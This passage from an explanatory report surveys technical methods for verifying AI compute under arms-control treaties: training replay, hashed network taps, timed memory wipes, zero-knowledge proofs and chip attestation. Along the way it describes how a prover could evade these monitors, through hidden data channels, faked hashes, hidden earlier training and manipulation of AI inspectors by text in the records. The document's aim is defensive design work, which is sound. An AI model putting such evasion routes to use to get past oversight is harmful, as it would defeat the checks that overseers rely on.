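Commitments and a joint random draw can provide the first two. An honest majority is much harder to secure between two powers with opposing allies. Each would also have reason to suspect a limit set by the other. The evidence is also a problem because OVIG does not keep data private during a check, so states would have to add a trusted cluster.

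The last assumption allows OVIG to check few intervals. If a provider falsifies one interval and the committee opens 5% of them, the chance of detection is 5%. A deposit still makes cheating unprofitable. In Su and colleagues' example, the required deposit rises from $493 to $2,436 if the committee checks 1% of intervals instead of 5%. A state that expects a military advantage from a forbidden model is unlikely to care about losing a deposit, so a treaty would need more checks or much heavier penalties.

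The experiments were also small compared with the runs a treaty would cover. In the cost estimates, the provider trained only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's roughly 4 billion weights. OVIG checks whether a provider followed a procedure someone else chose, whereas a state would write its own. A successful replay would show that the state followed its declared procedure, but the verifier would still have to check whether that procedure was allowed.

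### What exists in 2026

Shavit's proposal needs firmware that the owner cannot alter, physical access to sampled chips, complete transcripts and a place to replay them. None of these is ready for use between rival states, though parts of the technology exist.

Chips that accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer were available in 2023, and Nvidia had used such a mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. But no manufacturer is publicly known to sell AI chips that log snapshots of weights. Firmware that did so would have to find the weights in memory and distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to make that distinction and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Rivals would also have to trust the company that signs the firmware, which might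 cooperate with its government.

Physical access is mainly a political problem. Russia has let American inspectors examine its missiles under arms control treaties, but no agreement gives any state similar access to a rival's AI chips.

Transcripts are the closest to being available, since developers routinely save checkpoints during large training runs. Developers would also have to keep the exact order of the data and commit to everything at the right time. Storage should be manageable if checkpoints are far enough apart. In the OVIG example, saving every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage for a million steps from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. On the same schedule, a model with a trillion weights would need about 2,000 terabytes, or several times as much if the training method keeps extra values for each weight.

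No trusted cluster shared by rival states is publicly known. Cankaya's emulator could reduce the need for special chips when checking inference, but it does not replay training. A cluster for replaying training would have to be large. If a state used 100,000 chips for 90 days, replaying 1% of that work on 1,000 similar chips would take another 90 days.

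## Hashed network traffic at the edge of a data centre

A recorder on the cables outside the AI chips would not need the special firmware that Shavit's snapshots require in every chip. In a 2026 paper, Cankaya and colleagues describe such a recorder, the Secure Gateway Device, which sits where a data centre's internal network meets the outside world. It strips out places where the operator could hide a message, then hashes the traffic. The idea builds on what Harack and colleagues call a digital perimeter.

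The reasoning is that a secret computation is of little use to a state that cannot get the results out. If the verifier holds a hash of everything that left the building, and the prover can show that declared work produced it, then no hidden result left by that route. The device does not stop a hidden computation or check whether the declared work was allowed. Cankaya adds both functions in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published to get corrections from engineers and arms control specialists.

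### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question. The request arrives encrypted, a gateway at the edge of the data centre decrypts it, and it passes through the tap on its way to a server. The reply goes back the same way, usually one token at a time, each in its own small packet.

The tap cannot detect where one reply ends and the next begins, so it hashes the stream in groups of a fixed size, such as 150 packets of one token each. If this reply has 120 tokens and the next customer's has 70, the first hash covers all of this reply and the first 30 tokens of the next.

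Only the 32-byte hash goes to the verifier. The prover and the verifier each note when it arrives. The tap does not timestamp the hash, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message. The prover stores the packets and keeps a manifest, its own account of which hashes cover which requests, replies and files. It can give the verifier a version with only general labels, such as "prompt completion" or "file download".

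The following year, the verifier challenges that hash, sending its demand into the building over a one-way link. The prover must load the 150 packets into a sealed evaluation facility, along with both customers' requests, the model's weights and the technical details needed for an exact replay. Cankaya would put this facility, which might need only three server racks, inside the prover's data centre so that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

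The facility contains at least three separate groups of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each group receives the same data and takes the same steps:

1. It hashes the packets and compares the result with the challenged hash.
2. It reassembles the requests and replies and checks them against the manifest.
3. It runs the model again and compares the output with the recorded replies.
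4. It checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
5. It compares its verdict with those of the other groups.

The facility releases nothing unless the verdicts agree. If the prover has complied, the output can be as little as the hash that the verifier challenged. If a reply broke a rule, the facility can release the hashes of the offending data without the verifier's staff reading the data itself.

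A check can fail in several ways. If the packets are missing or do not match the hash, the prover has failed the challenge outright. If the replay gives a different reply, the prover may have lied about the work or the settings, or the equipment may be faulty. If the groups of computers disagree, the check produces no verdict and an investigation begins. Cankaya does not say how anyone would conduct it.

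Checking whether the work was allowed can be the hardest step. A computer can easily compare a model with an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation helped a covert influence campaign takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using language models as inspectors, although text in the records could manipulate them and they would raise some false alarms. Since the prover has to keep its records, the verifier could later re-examine old traffic with better software, so a prover that cheats would have to evade detection by programs that do not exist yet.

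One successful replay reveals little about what else the chips were doing. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful replays would show that the data centre had neither the time nor the spare capacity for hidden work. This argument holds only if the verifier also knows how much work the chips could have done in total, and methods for this accounting are still in development.

### Glass instead of a shared chip

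Each side has good reason to distrust a network tap built by the other. The verifier's tap would read every customer's messages, and the prover's could hash whatever the prover liked. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, but according to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuitry, by altering the chemical treatment of its material. This sabotage is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

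The only parts that both sides must trust in this design are simple optical ones. The most important is the splitter, which copies a signal travelling through a glass fibre. The simplest kind consists of two fibres fused so that some of the light in one passes into the other. A splitter has no electronics that could alter or store a message. Inspectors can examine one under a microscope, or remove it without notice and take it to a laboratory.

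At the tap, the verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and the prover supplies the device that forwards them. Splitters let each side check the other:

- One splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier's processor sends. The prover has the same packets, so it can recompute the hashes and would notice any extra data.
- The processor might still signal through the timing or physical properties of its light. The prover's device therefore converts the hashes into electrical signals and sends them on as new light, on its own schedule.
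- The prover's device could alter the hashes as it forwards them. A second splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's processor, which compares it with what it sent.

The verifier's processor must be able to raise an alarm when it finds a mismatch, but secrets could also leak through the alarm channel. Cankaya lists a sufficiently secure alarm channel as an open problem.

The evaluation facility works on the same principle. Replaying a large model quickly takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex for either side to be sure of. Each side can therefore use a small, trusted computer to supervise a fast, untrusted one. The small computer passes on the model and the request but withholds the recorded reply, so the fast machine cannot fake a match. The small computer then compares the fast machine's output with the recorded reply. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, an academic prototype,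 as a partial precedent. It uses a small circuit, described in only 3,543 lines of hardware code, to check a full processor's work before releasing any results.

Comparing machines gives little protection if they all have the same flaw, so their hardware and software should come from independent sources. Requiring the machines to agree also creates a small leak. The verifier's machine could disagree on purpose, and the verifier would learn one bit about the data inside from each blocked result. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate. The limit would have to be strict, because the verifier's programmable machines have access to the model's weights and customers' messages, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

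### Random numbers that neither side controls

Every packet has a header containing delivery information. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so a sender could use them to hide a message. The gateway therefore overwrites these fields with new values. It cannot generate these values with a fixed formula, because outsiders who could predict them might hijack connections. But if either the prover or the verifier chose the values alone, that party could hide a message in them.

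Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol, a version of the joint draw described earlier. Each side brings its own random number generator, which commits to a whole list of numbers. Once both lists are open, the devices combine them bit by bit, for example with the operation XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the prover's number is 10110010 and the verifier's is 01101100, the result is

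$$10110010 \oplus 01101100 = 11011110$$

If the prover drew its bits at random, each bit of the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the verifier contributed. The same is true with the roles reversed, so only one side needs to be honest for the result to be random. The paper does not prescribe a commitment scheme, but a plain hash should be adequate, because a long list of random bits is already impossible to guess.

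The devices generate the numbers in bulk beforehand and use them in strict order, so packets do not have to wait. Both sides can watch the outgoing packets through splitters and confirm that the gateway used the right number each time.

The verifier, rather than the coin flips, decides which records the facility checks, and it can challenge any hash as often as it likes. This would be dangerous if the verifier could read the records it challenged, but its staff see only a verdict. They might still learn something from the verdict on a carefully chosen record.

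### Storage, delay and cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper AI chips, all handling customer requests. They deliberately assume very inefficient record-keeping, in which every token has its own packet and hash, with about 200 bytes of packaging around it and no compression.

| Quantity | Upper estimate |
|---|---|
| Tokens produced | 200 million a second |
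| Traffic leaving the data centre | 40 gigabytes a second |
| Hashes stored by the verifier | 200 petabytes a year |
| Traffic stored by the prover | 1,260 petabytes a year |
| Disks for the prover's traffic | about €22.5 million for a year's records |

The price covers only the disks for one copy, without servers, electricity or backups, but it would be less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would reduce the verifier's share to 2 petabytes a year. But very large groups make checking slow. If one hash covered a month of traffic, the facility would have to repeat a month of work to check it.

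Hashing very few tokens together puts secrecy at risk because the tap does not add a nonce. A model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so a verifier could identify a single hashed token by trying them all. Packets usually also contain details that are hard to guess, such as the time of the reply, but a future format might leave these out. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip built for Bitcoin mining could try $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ possibilities in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one, the chip could recover a passage of up to about seven tokens in that time. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together. The same chip would need about 160 million years to try the $10^{30}$ possibilities for ten tokens.

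The gateway also delays traffic slightly, because it holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule to remove any message hidden in their timing. The paper puts this delay at 10 to 100 milliseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds for a model to produce one token. A customer would see the reply begin slightly later and then continue at its normal speed. The links between chips inside a data centre are much more sensitive to delay, which is one reason for putting the gateway at the edge.

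Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* prices the parts for a full installation at a data centre with 200,000 chips at $885,000, even if the traffic is 100 times greater than the customers' replies alone. That is about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a data centre built by the AI company xAI. Optical taps on the links between chips and storage inside the building would cost more, roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the total.

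These are mostly prices for parts. Guards, inspectors and an evaluation facility at every site would be extra, and could easily cost more than the taps. The complete gateway has not been built, and the performance figures come largely from other equipment. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/8,000 of the traffic in the table. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and a stock exchange in Frankfurt uses 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic.

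### Guards, hidden links and unexplained output

The design assumes that someone physically guards the data centre. Cankaya's draft calls for continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, of the cables to the taps, and of everyone who enters and the equipment they touch. Sensors would monitor the servers for unusual radio signals and sounds. Inspectors would examine the optical parts and the sensors at random intervals. A prover that suspects some inspectors are spies could insist on mixed teams whose members watch each other. No state now gives a rival nearly this much access to its AI data centres.

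The second assumption is that no unmonitored link connects the chips to the outside. Information could escape by radio, through power lines or as heat. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a page of text would take less than a minute. The limit therefore protects well against the secret removal of a model but poorly against a hidden computation with a short answer. To catch such a computation, the verifier would also need evidence of how busy the chips were.

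The third assumption is that recorded input can explain everything that leaves the data centre. The largest gap is in the AI's replies. If replay is not exact, the check has to tolerate small differences between the original and replayed replies, and a prover could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still be hidden this way. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the prover controls every reply. Exact replay, which researchers have shown for some models in use, could close most of the gap. Two smaller channels would remain, the timing of connections and apparent equipment failures, and the failures could carry only about one kilobit a day.

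The device does not limit incoming hidden messages, because customers can write whatever they like. A secret instruction could therefore easily reach the chips, even if a large result could not get out.

Some outgoing traffic, such as remote logins, file transfers and temperature readings, is unrelated to replies. The agreement would need rules on how much of this traffic the prover may send. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that making an entire data centre repeatable would be so burdensome that companies would move serious work to hardware outside the agreement. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal for models in use. The reader accepted this but maintained that training was much harder.

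Training is also harder to monitor than serving customers. When chips are only serving customers, a monitored unit can be as small as a few hundred of them, and little traffic has to cross its boundary. Training may require a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the very fast links inside it. If a training run spans several data centres, the traffic between them is also enormous. Cankaya suggests treating each data centre as a separate unit and sampling its links at random, so that the prover cannot predict which one the verifier will record. He thinks it is most practical to begin with models in use and rely on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

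### Timed memory challenges

A tap at the edge misses data that stays inside the building. A hidden model, or the unfinished results of a secret training run, could sit in a server's memory between declared jobs. A memory challenge tests for this by asking the machine for data that it must return quickly. The verifier can ask for part of the data that the prover claims to hold. It can instead have the prover fill the whole memory with random-looking numbers, which would leave no room for anything else, and then ask for some of them.

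*Memory Wipes*, by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm that works on AI verification, describes the firm's experiments with the second method. Sending enough random data to fill a rack would take two to three hours, so the firm has the machine generate the numbers itself from a short key supplied by the verifier. Each number is a hash that depends on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and sets a time limit for the reply. A prover that had kept a hidden file in place of some of the numbers would have to recalculate them within that limit.

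The test is secure only if the prover can't do that. Amodo allows one millisecond for an answer, and its processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second. In that time it could manage

$$40.9 \times 10^6 \times 0.001 = 40{,}900$$

hashes, while recalculating a missing number takes at least 65,536. A processor 1.6 times faster would remove this margin, so the verifier has to estimate the speed of its rival's hardware, as it does with a time-lock puzzle. Here it can easily allow for a mistake. By Amodo's scaling rule, doubling the number of hashes needed adds only about 13% to the work of filling the memory.

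A millisecond is also long enough to fetch data from another machine. According to Cankaya, a server reads its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds and can get data from a neighbour in one or two microseconds. The prover must therefore fill the memory of all connected machines at once, or disconnect them from each other. A faster test might tell one server's memory from another's, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this over a network.

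The working demonstration so far used a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Amodo's program overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. The firm also used hashing speeds it measured on a server with Nvidia H200 chips to estimate that wiping the memory of one tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks.

Disks are much slower to wipe. A one-terabyte drive that could supposedly write 4,000 megabytes a second took an hour and 35 minutes to fill, averaging about 160 megabytes a second. At that speed, wiping the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. If the treaty required weekly wipes, a tray would be out of service about 14% of the time if the disks were included, compared with about 0.4% if they weren't. Amodo is therefore looking at ways to wipe disks in parallel or keep storage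 away from the chips.

A wipe will always miss some memory, because the machine needs it to run the wiping program. Amodo hopes to keep this below one gibibyte, which is far too little for a large model but enough for a great deal of text. Network switches and other equipment also have memory, and the firm has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

### Prototypes and the people building them

Amodo Design is also building a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026). The replay uses the statistical test by Karvonen and colleagues, which accepts small differences, so the pilot will not by itself show that exact replay can close the largest gap in the design. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a related Amodo prototype that limits the bandwidth available to each tray of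 chips. Training needs much faster links between chips than answering customers does, so a low limit could hinder training without requiring the verifier to examine the traffic.

Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. That team has authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. The gateway most needs this kind of evidence because it is meant to withstand a great power's intelligence services, and tests without an attacker cannot show whether it would.

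Much of the engineering has not begun or has fallen behind. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a tap that hashes packets, Amodo assessed 17 areas of work needed for taps and replay and rated only four as active. Cankaya notes that nobody has built a header-cleaning device with its functions fixed in hardware, which would be harder to tamper with than the reprogrammed network switch in the most advanced version so far. It is also unclear how rivals would install the taps securely or power them.

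The field is very small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a workshop in Berkeley, California, where about 40 people largely agreed on the outline of a first system, which combines devices that can be added to an existing data centre with a sealed cluster for checks. The participants found almost no researchers in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. The design requires each side to build processors it trusts and to inspect the other side's optical parts, so American and European engineers cannot finish it alone.

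## Zero-knowledge proofs about a training run

The sealed facility in Cankaya's design has to load the prover's weights and customer messages onto machines that the verifier partly supplies. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover could instead run the check on its own computers and send the verifier only a proof that its hidden data pass.

### Proving that a sealed record obeys a rule

A zero-knowledge proof involves a program that both sides have read and an input that only the prover has. The prover publicly claims that the program gives a certain output on that input and attaches a short proof, which the verifier can usually check much faster than it could run the program.

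Suppose a state has sealed the chip counts of its four sites in a Merkle tree, and a treaty allows it 200,000 chips in total. With commitments alone, it would have to open all four counts to show that it complies. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can keep them sealed. The state runs a program that takes the four counts and their nonces, recomputes the top hash, and outputs "yes" if that hash matches the one the verifier holds and the counts add up to no more than 200,000. It then proves to the verifier that the output is "yes" without revealing the counts or their exact total. The proofs in the Warhead Passport work the same way.

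To make the proof, the prover turns the program's run into a long list of small equations, called constraints, that all the intermediate values must satisfy. The verifier does not check them one by one. It relies on random questions that a false answer is very unlikely to survive. An old test for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computing in AI models, shows why this works. Suppose the prover claims that

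$$AB = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix} = C$$

The verifier picks a random vector, say $r = (2, 3)$, and checks whether $A(Br) = Cr$. Both sides equal $(104, 236)$. If the prover had written 23 instead of 22, the right side would have started with 107. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

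This test hides nothing, but zero-knowledge systems apply related tests to committed values. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, the test that most provers for large models rely on. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds of questions, so a sum of a billion terms needs about 30 rounds.

### What proofs have cost so far

Making a proof takes much more computation than checking one. An early system, ZKML, took about an hour to prove one run of an 81-million-weight version of GPT-2 (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, June 2026). In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. The proof was under 200 kilobytes.

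Xia and colleagues list the computational overheads that later projects reported. The projects used different hardware and security levels, so the figures indicate the general scale but can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | What it proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | One run of GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | Text generated by Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
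| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |
| Attestable (2026) | Text generated by Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 53 tokens a second |

The two fine-tuning systems in the review, VeriLoRA and the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), adjust only a small add-on to the model. The second system's proof should fail if the trainer uses a forbidden example or skips an update. Proving one step takes 17 to 31 seconds, but the review found no model size for that timing.

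Attestable's figure, which comes from the company's own blog, is far better than the others but much less certain. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, as of 12 August nobody outside the company could rerun the benchmark, and the company had not said which proof system it used.

For a data centre, the most useful figure is how much longer the proof takes than the work itself. Xia and colleagues measured this on their own machines. Proving one layer of a 7-billion-weight model took 249 to 341 times as long as running it, and proving a fine-tuning step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step. If an operator gives a fraction $x$ of its chips to proofs, and proofs take $s$ times as long as the work, the share of the work it can prove is

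$$\frac{x}{s(1-x)}$$

The table applies this to a data centre that uses a tenth of its chips for proofs. The first row compares Attestable's claim with the data centre in Cankaya and colleagues' storage estimate, where each chip produces up to 2,000 tokens a second. The models differ, so that row is only a rough guide.

| Type of work | Slowdown | Share proved with 10% of the chips | Capacity left if every computation needs a proof |
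|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Attestable's claim | about 38 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Inference, measured | 249–341 | 0.03–0.04% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Fine-tuning, measured | 5,000–11,100 | 0.001–0.002% | 0.01–0.02% |

A treaty that required a proof for everything would therefore shut the data centre down, but a verifier that can challenge random records needs proofs only for the records it challenges. At zkLLM's speed, one A100 would take about 714 hours to produce 3,200 proofs, so 30 A100s could answer 3,200 challenges a day. A larger model would need more chips, but a large data centre could spare them.

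### Tying a proof to a real training run

Training is much harder to prove because a single run has many thousands of steps, each using thousands of chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They propose a protocol that they expect to add only 2% to 10%. It saves mainly by committing to everything but proving only a random sample.

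Before training, the prover writes a specification of one complete training step. This lists the model's layers, the precision of the numbers, the order of the data, the random seed and the way the chips exchange results. The specification stays secret, and the prover publishes only

$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \parallel R(\text{data}) \parallel R(\text{initial weights})\big)$$

where $R$ is the top hash of a Merkle tree. The program that checks the proofs is public and is the same for every model, so inspectors need to study it only once.

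During training, the chips hash six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights in 126 layers, that comes to 756 top hashes and about 35 gigabytes of data per step. The prover links each step's hashes to the previous step's.

So far all the evidence comes from the prover, which could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The protocol therefore places network taps on the links between servers. Unlike the gateway described earlier, which sits at the edge of the building, these taps record the partial results that servers exchange while they train. A cheaper version uses programmable network cards that sign a record of the traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider these cards too weak against a well-resourced adversary and suitable only as a first stage.

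Before training, the verifier also commits to the random seed that will select the challenges, and it reveals the seed only after the prover's chain of hashes is final. This prevents the verifier from changing the challenges after seeing the hashes.

### Checking one number

When the verifier challenges a step, the prover loads the stored weights and repeats the step on its ordinary chips. It then feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. The virtual machine runs only the checking program, not the training itself. The program makes the following checks on one randomly chosen number in a layer's output.

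1. Open the inputs that went into the number and compare them with their committed hash.
2. Do the same for the weights.
3. Multiply and add these values in the declared order, and confirm that the result is the committed output.
4. Apply the layer's activation function by looking up the result in a table of all 65,536 possible values.
5. If the layer sent the result to another server, find the same value in the message that the tap hashed.

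All of this happens inside the proof, so the verifier sees only hashes and the word "pass".

The protocol departs from earlier systems in step 3. The random-vector test fails on real AI hardware because rounding can make $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ differ even when the chip calculated $C$ correctly. Earlier systems convert the model to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would prove the one the chips normally run. Their checker splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, which are all integers, and confirms that every multiplication, addition and rounding followed the standard rules.

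A zero-knowledge proof needs about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. A single matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B would need about $5 \times 10^{13}$ constraints, so the checker recalculates only 4,605 random entries, which takes about $7 \times 10^9$ constraints. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing them all is $0.99^{4605}$, or about 1 in $10^{20}$. But the product has 33.5 million entries, so the check would miss a single false entry more than 99.9% of the time.

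### Opening, step and policy proofs

The prover gives the opening proof before the run. The verifier picks random examples from the committed data. The prover trains on them for one step, starting from the committed initial weights, and proves that it followed the specification. The prover could not have prepared the result in advance, because it did not know which examples the verifier would pick. The proof shows that the specification describes a program that runs on the prover's machines.

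Step proofs check the rest of the run by sampling, as in the list above. Each proof can cover a single operation, one layer or a whole step. Each layer's output must have the same hash as the next layer's input, and each step must start from the weights the previous step produced.

A policy proof adds a rule that the prover declared before training. For a cap on computation, every step proof carries a running total,

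$$F_t = F_{t-1} + f, \qquad F_t \le F_{\max}$$

where $f$ is the number of operations in one step, worked out from the secret specification. Llama 3.1 405B took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Spread over 100,000 steps, that is $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ each. Under a cap of $10^{25}$, the total would exceed the limit at step 26,316, and the prover could not produce a valid proof for that step. Other policy proofs could show that the run included no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier flagged less than a set fraction of the data.

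### Estimated costs and missing parts

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B:

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the results exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight chips |
| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate; a test version was about twice as slow |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | about $50,000 a year | Estimate |
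| Answering 10,610 challenges | $326,000 | Estimate |

The low price of the challenges is a little misleading, because only ten of them cover a whole step, at about $14,000 each, and most check a single operation. The paper's security analysis instead uses an example with 1,000 sampled steps. If 1% of all steps were false, that sample would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all of them. Proving 1,000 steps in full would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the budget, and the verifier would still have only a 1% chance of sampling one particular false step out of 100,000.

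Checking a cap on computation takes far fewer challenges. A prover that secretly uses a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared leaves obvious discrepancies. If it trains on twice the declared data, for example, half of the steps use examples outside the committed set, and seven random openings expose this with over 99% probability. The paper estimates that checking a cap costs $15,000 to $25,000.

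The check comes late, because the security analysis assumes that the verifier reveals its seed at the end of the run, when the prover already has the finished model. Dividing the run into periods and checking each one as it closes would give earlier warning, but the paper does not prove that this version is secure. Sampling the whole run afterwards also requires the prover to keep the weights from every step, about 81 petabytes here, or to replay the run exactly from saved checkpoints.

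Researchers have measured repeatable training and hashing speed, but the complete protocol does not yet exist. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. Their first target is a model of one million weights, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The taps would have to hash more than 400 gigabits a second, and someone must work out which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model.

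They list 13 such problems and expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The three-year estimate seems optimistic, because the project's central proof has not worked even at small scale.

The first version would also leave out much of how developers now train leading models, including reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The taps cannot capture traffic between chips in the same server. Honest provers would also fail some checks, because chips occasionally make silent errors. A run of this size might contain 100 to 1,000 such errors, and no established test distinguishes them from deliberate changes.

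### Cryptographic assumptions

These systems all assume that the prover cannot find two records with the same hash. The training protocol uses SHA-256 in the taps and Poseidon, a newer function, on the chips. Checking an opening in a Merkle tree takes about 1,500 constraints with Poseidon and 150,000 with SHA-256. The security arguments also treat hash outputs as perfectly random, a common simplification in cryptography.

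Some proof systems need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret number and then destroys the number. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs, so rivals would have to generate it jointly or avoid such systems. The core of the training protocol needs no trusted setup, although one optional way of shortening its proofs does. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a system for proving the outputs of a DeepSeek model, also without a trusted setup.

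Quantum computers threaten many existing provers, including zkLLM, because their commitments rely on elliptic curves. A state with a large enough quantum computer could forge new proofs, but proofs the verifier accepted before such machines existed would still be good evidence. Proof systems based only on hashes are plausibly safe, but Xia and colleagues found none that could handle a large language model from start to finish. In their test on one block of a model, a hash-based version was about a third faster than the elliptic-curve versions, but its proof was about seven times larger.

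Mathematics does not solve the problem of trusting the taps. Their hashes include a secret key to stop the verifier from guessing the traffic, so the verifier must not know the key even if it owns the tap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not address a prover that gains control of the tap. Rival states would need something like Cankaya's optical splitters to rule this out.

Software can also fail. Xia and colleagues tested modified zkLLM code in which the proof was not tied to the values of the weights, so they could change the weights and the proof would still pass.

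### What a valid proof leaves open

The checks for extra data or extra steps work only on machines the verifier is watching. A second run in a hidden facility would produce no commitments and no recorded traffic, so every proof about the declared run would remain valid.

A prover could also hide earlier training. The opening proof shows that the run started from the committed initial weights, but the basic protocol does not show that those weights were random. A state could train a model in secret, commit to the result as its initial weights, and count operations only from there. Shavit's rule that the initial weights must come from a short seed would prevent this, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a similar check as a future addition.

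Even a complete proof shows only that the stated rule was followed. If the rule is that a classifier must flag less than 1% of the data, the proof shows that it did, but not that the classifier is accurate. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider chooses weights that make a large model compute only what a much smaller one could, while the proof that the large model ran correctly remains valid.

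*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished model instead of the training run. The prover commits to the model's weights, the verifier then chooses test questions, and the prover proves the model's score on them. The questions could test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The computation needed does not depend on how long the training took. Proving the main operations for a 13-billion-weight model took 131 seconds per 512-token test, so 1,000 tests would take about 36 hours on one A100. A good score is more direct evidence of safety than a correct training record, but it covers only the questions asked. The proof also uses a copy of the model rounded to whole numbers.

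Some safety questions depend on human judgement or a physical experiment, so no program can answer them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves in a standard theoretical model that no zero-knowledge method can cover all computations that rely on such outside answers. Such a method becomes possible if the source signs each answer. For instance, a panel of experts could sign its verdict on a model. The prover could then show that the signed verdict meets the treaty's standard without revealing the confidential details, though the proof would be no more reliable than the panel.

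## Trusted chips that report on or enforce the rules

Proving an AI computation in zero knowledge can take thousands of times as long as the computation itself. A chip that both sides trusted could report what it had run and sign the report, which takes a fraction of a second. Some commercial chips already produce such reports, and a more ambitious design would also stop computations that break a treaty. But the verifier would have to trust a device in the prover's own building.

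### Attestation in chips already on sale

An attestation is a signed statement by a device about the software it is running. Nvidia's H100 can produce one in its confidential-computing mode, which isolates a customer's work so that the server's owner cannot read it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, describes how this works. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It then signs a report on its state, and a protected part of the server's main processor checks the report.

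The basic report identifies the software the chip loaded at the start. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how companies are extending this to training. The hardware keys also sign a temporary key, which signs all the data and code loaded later. If the developer gives an auditor the full logs, the auditor can check them against the signatures.

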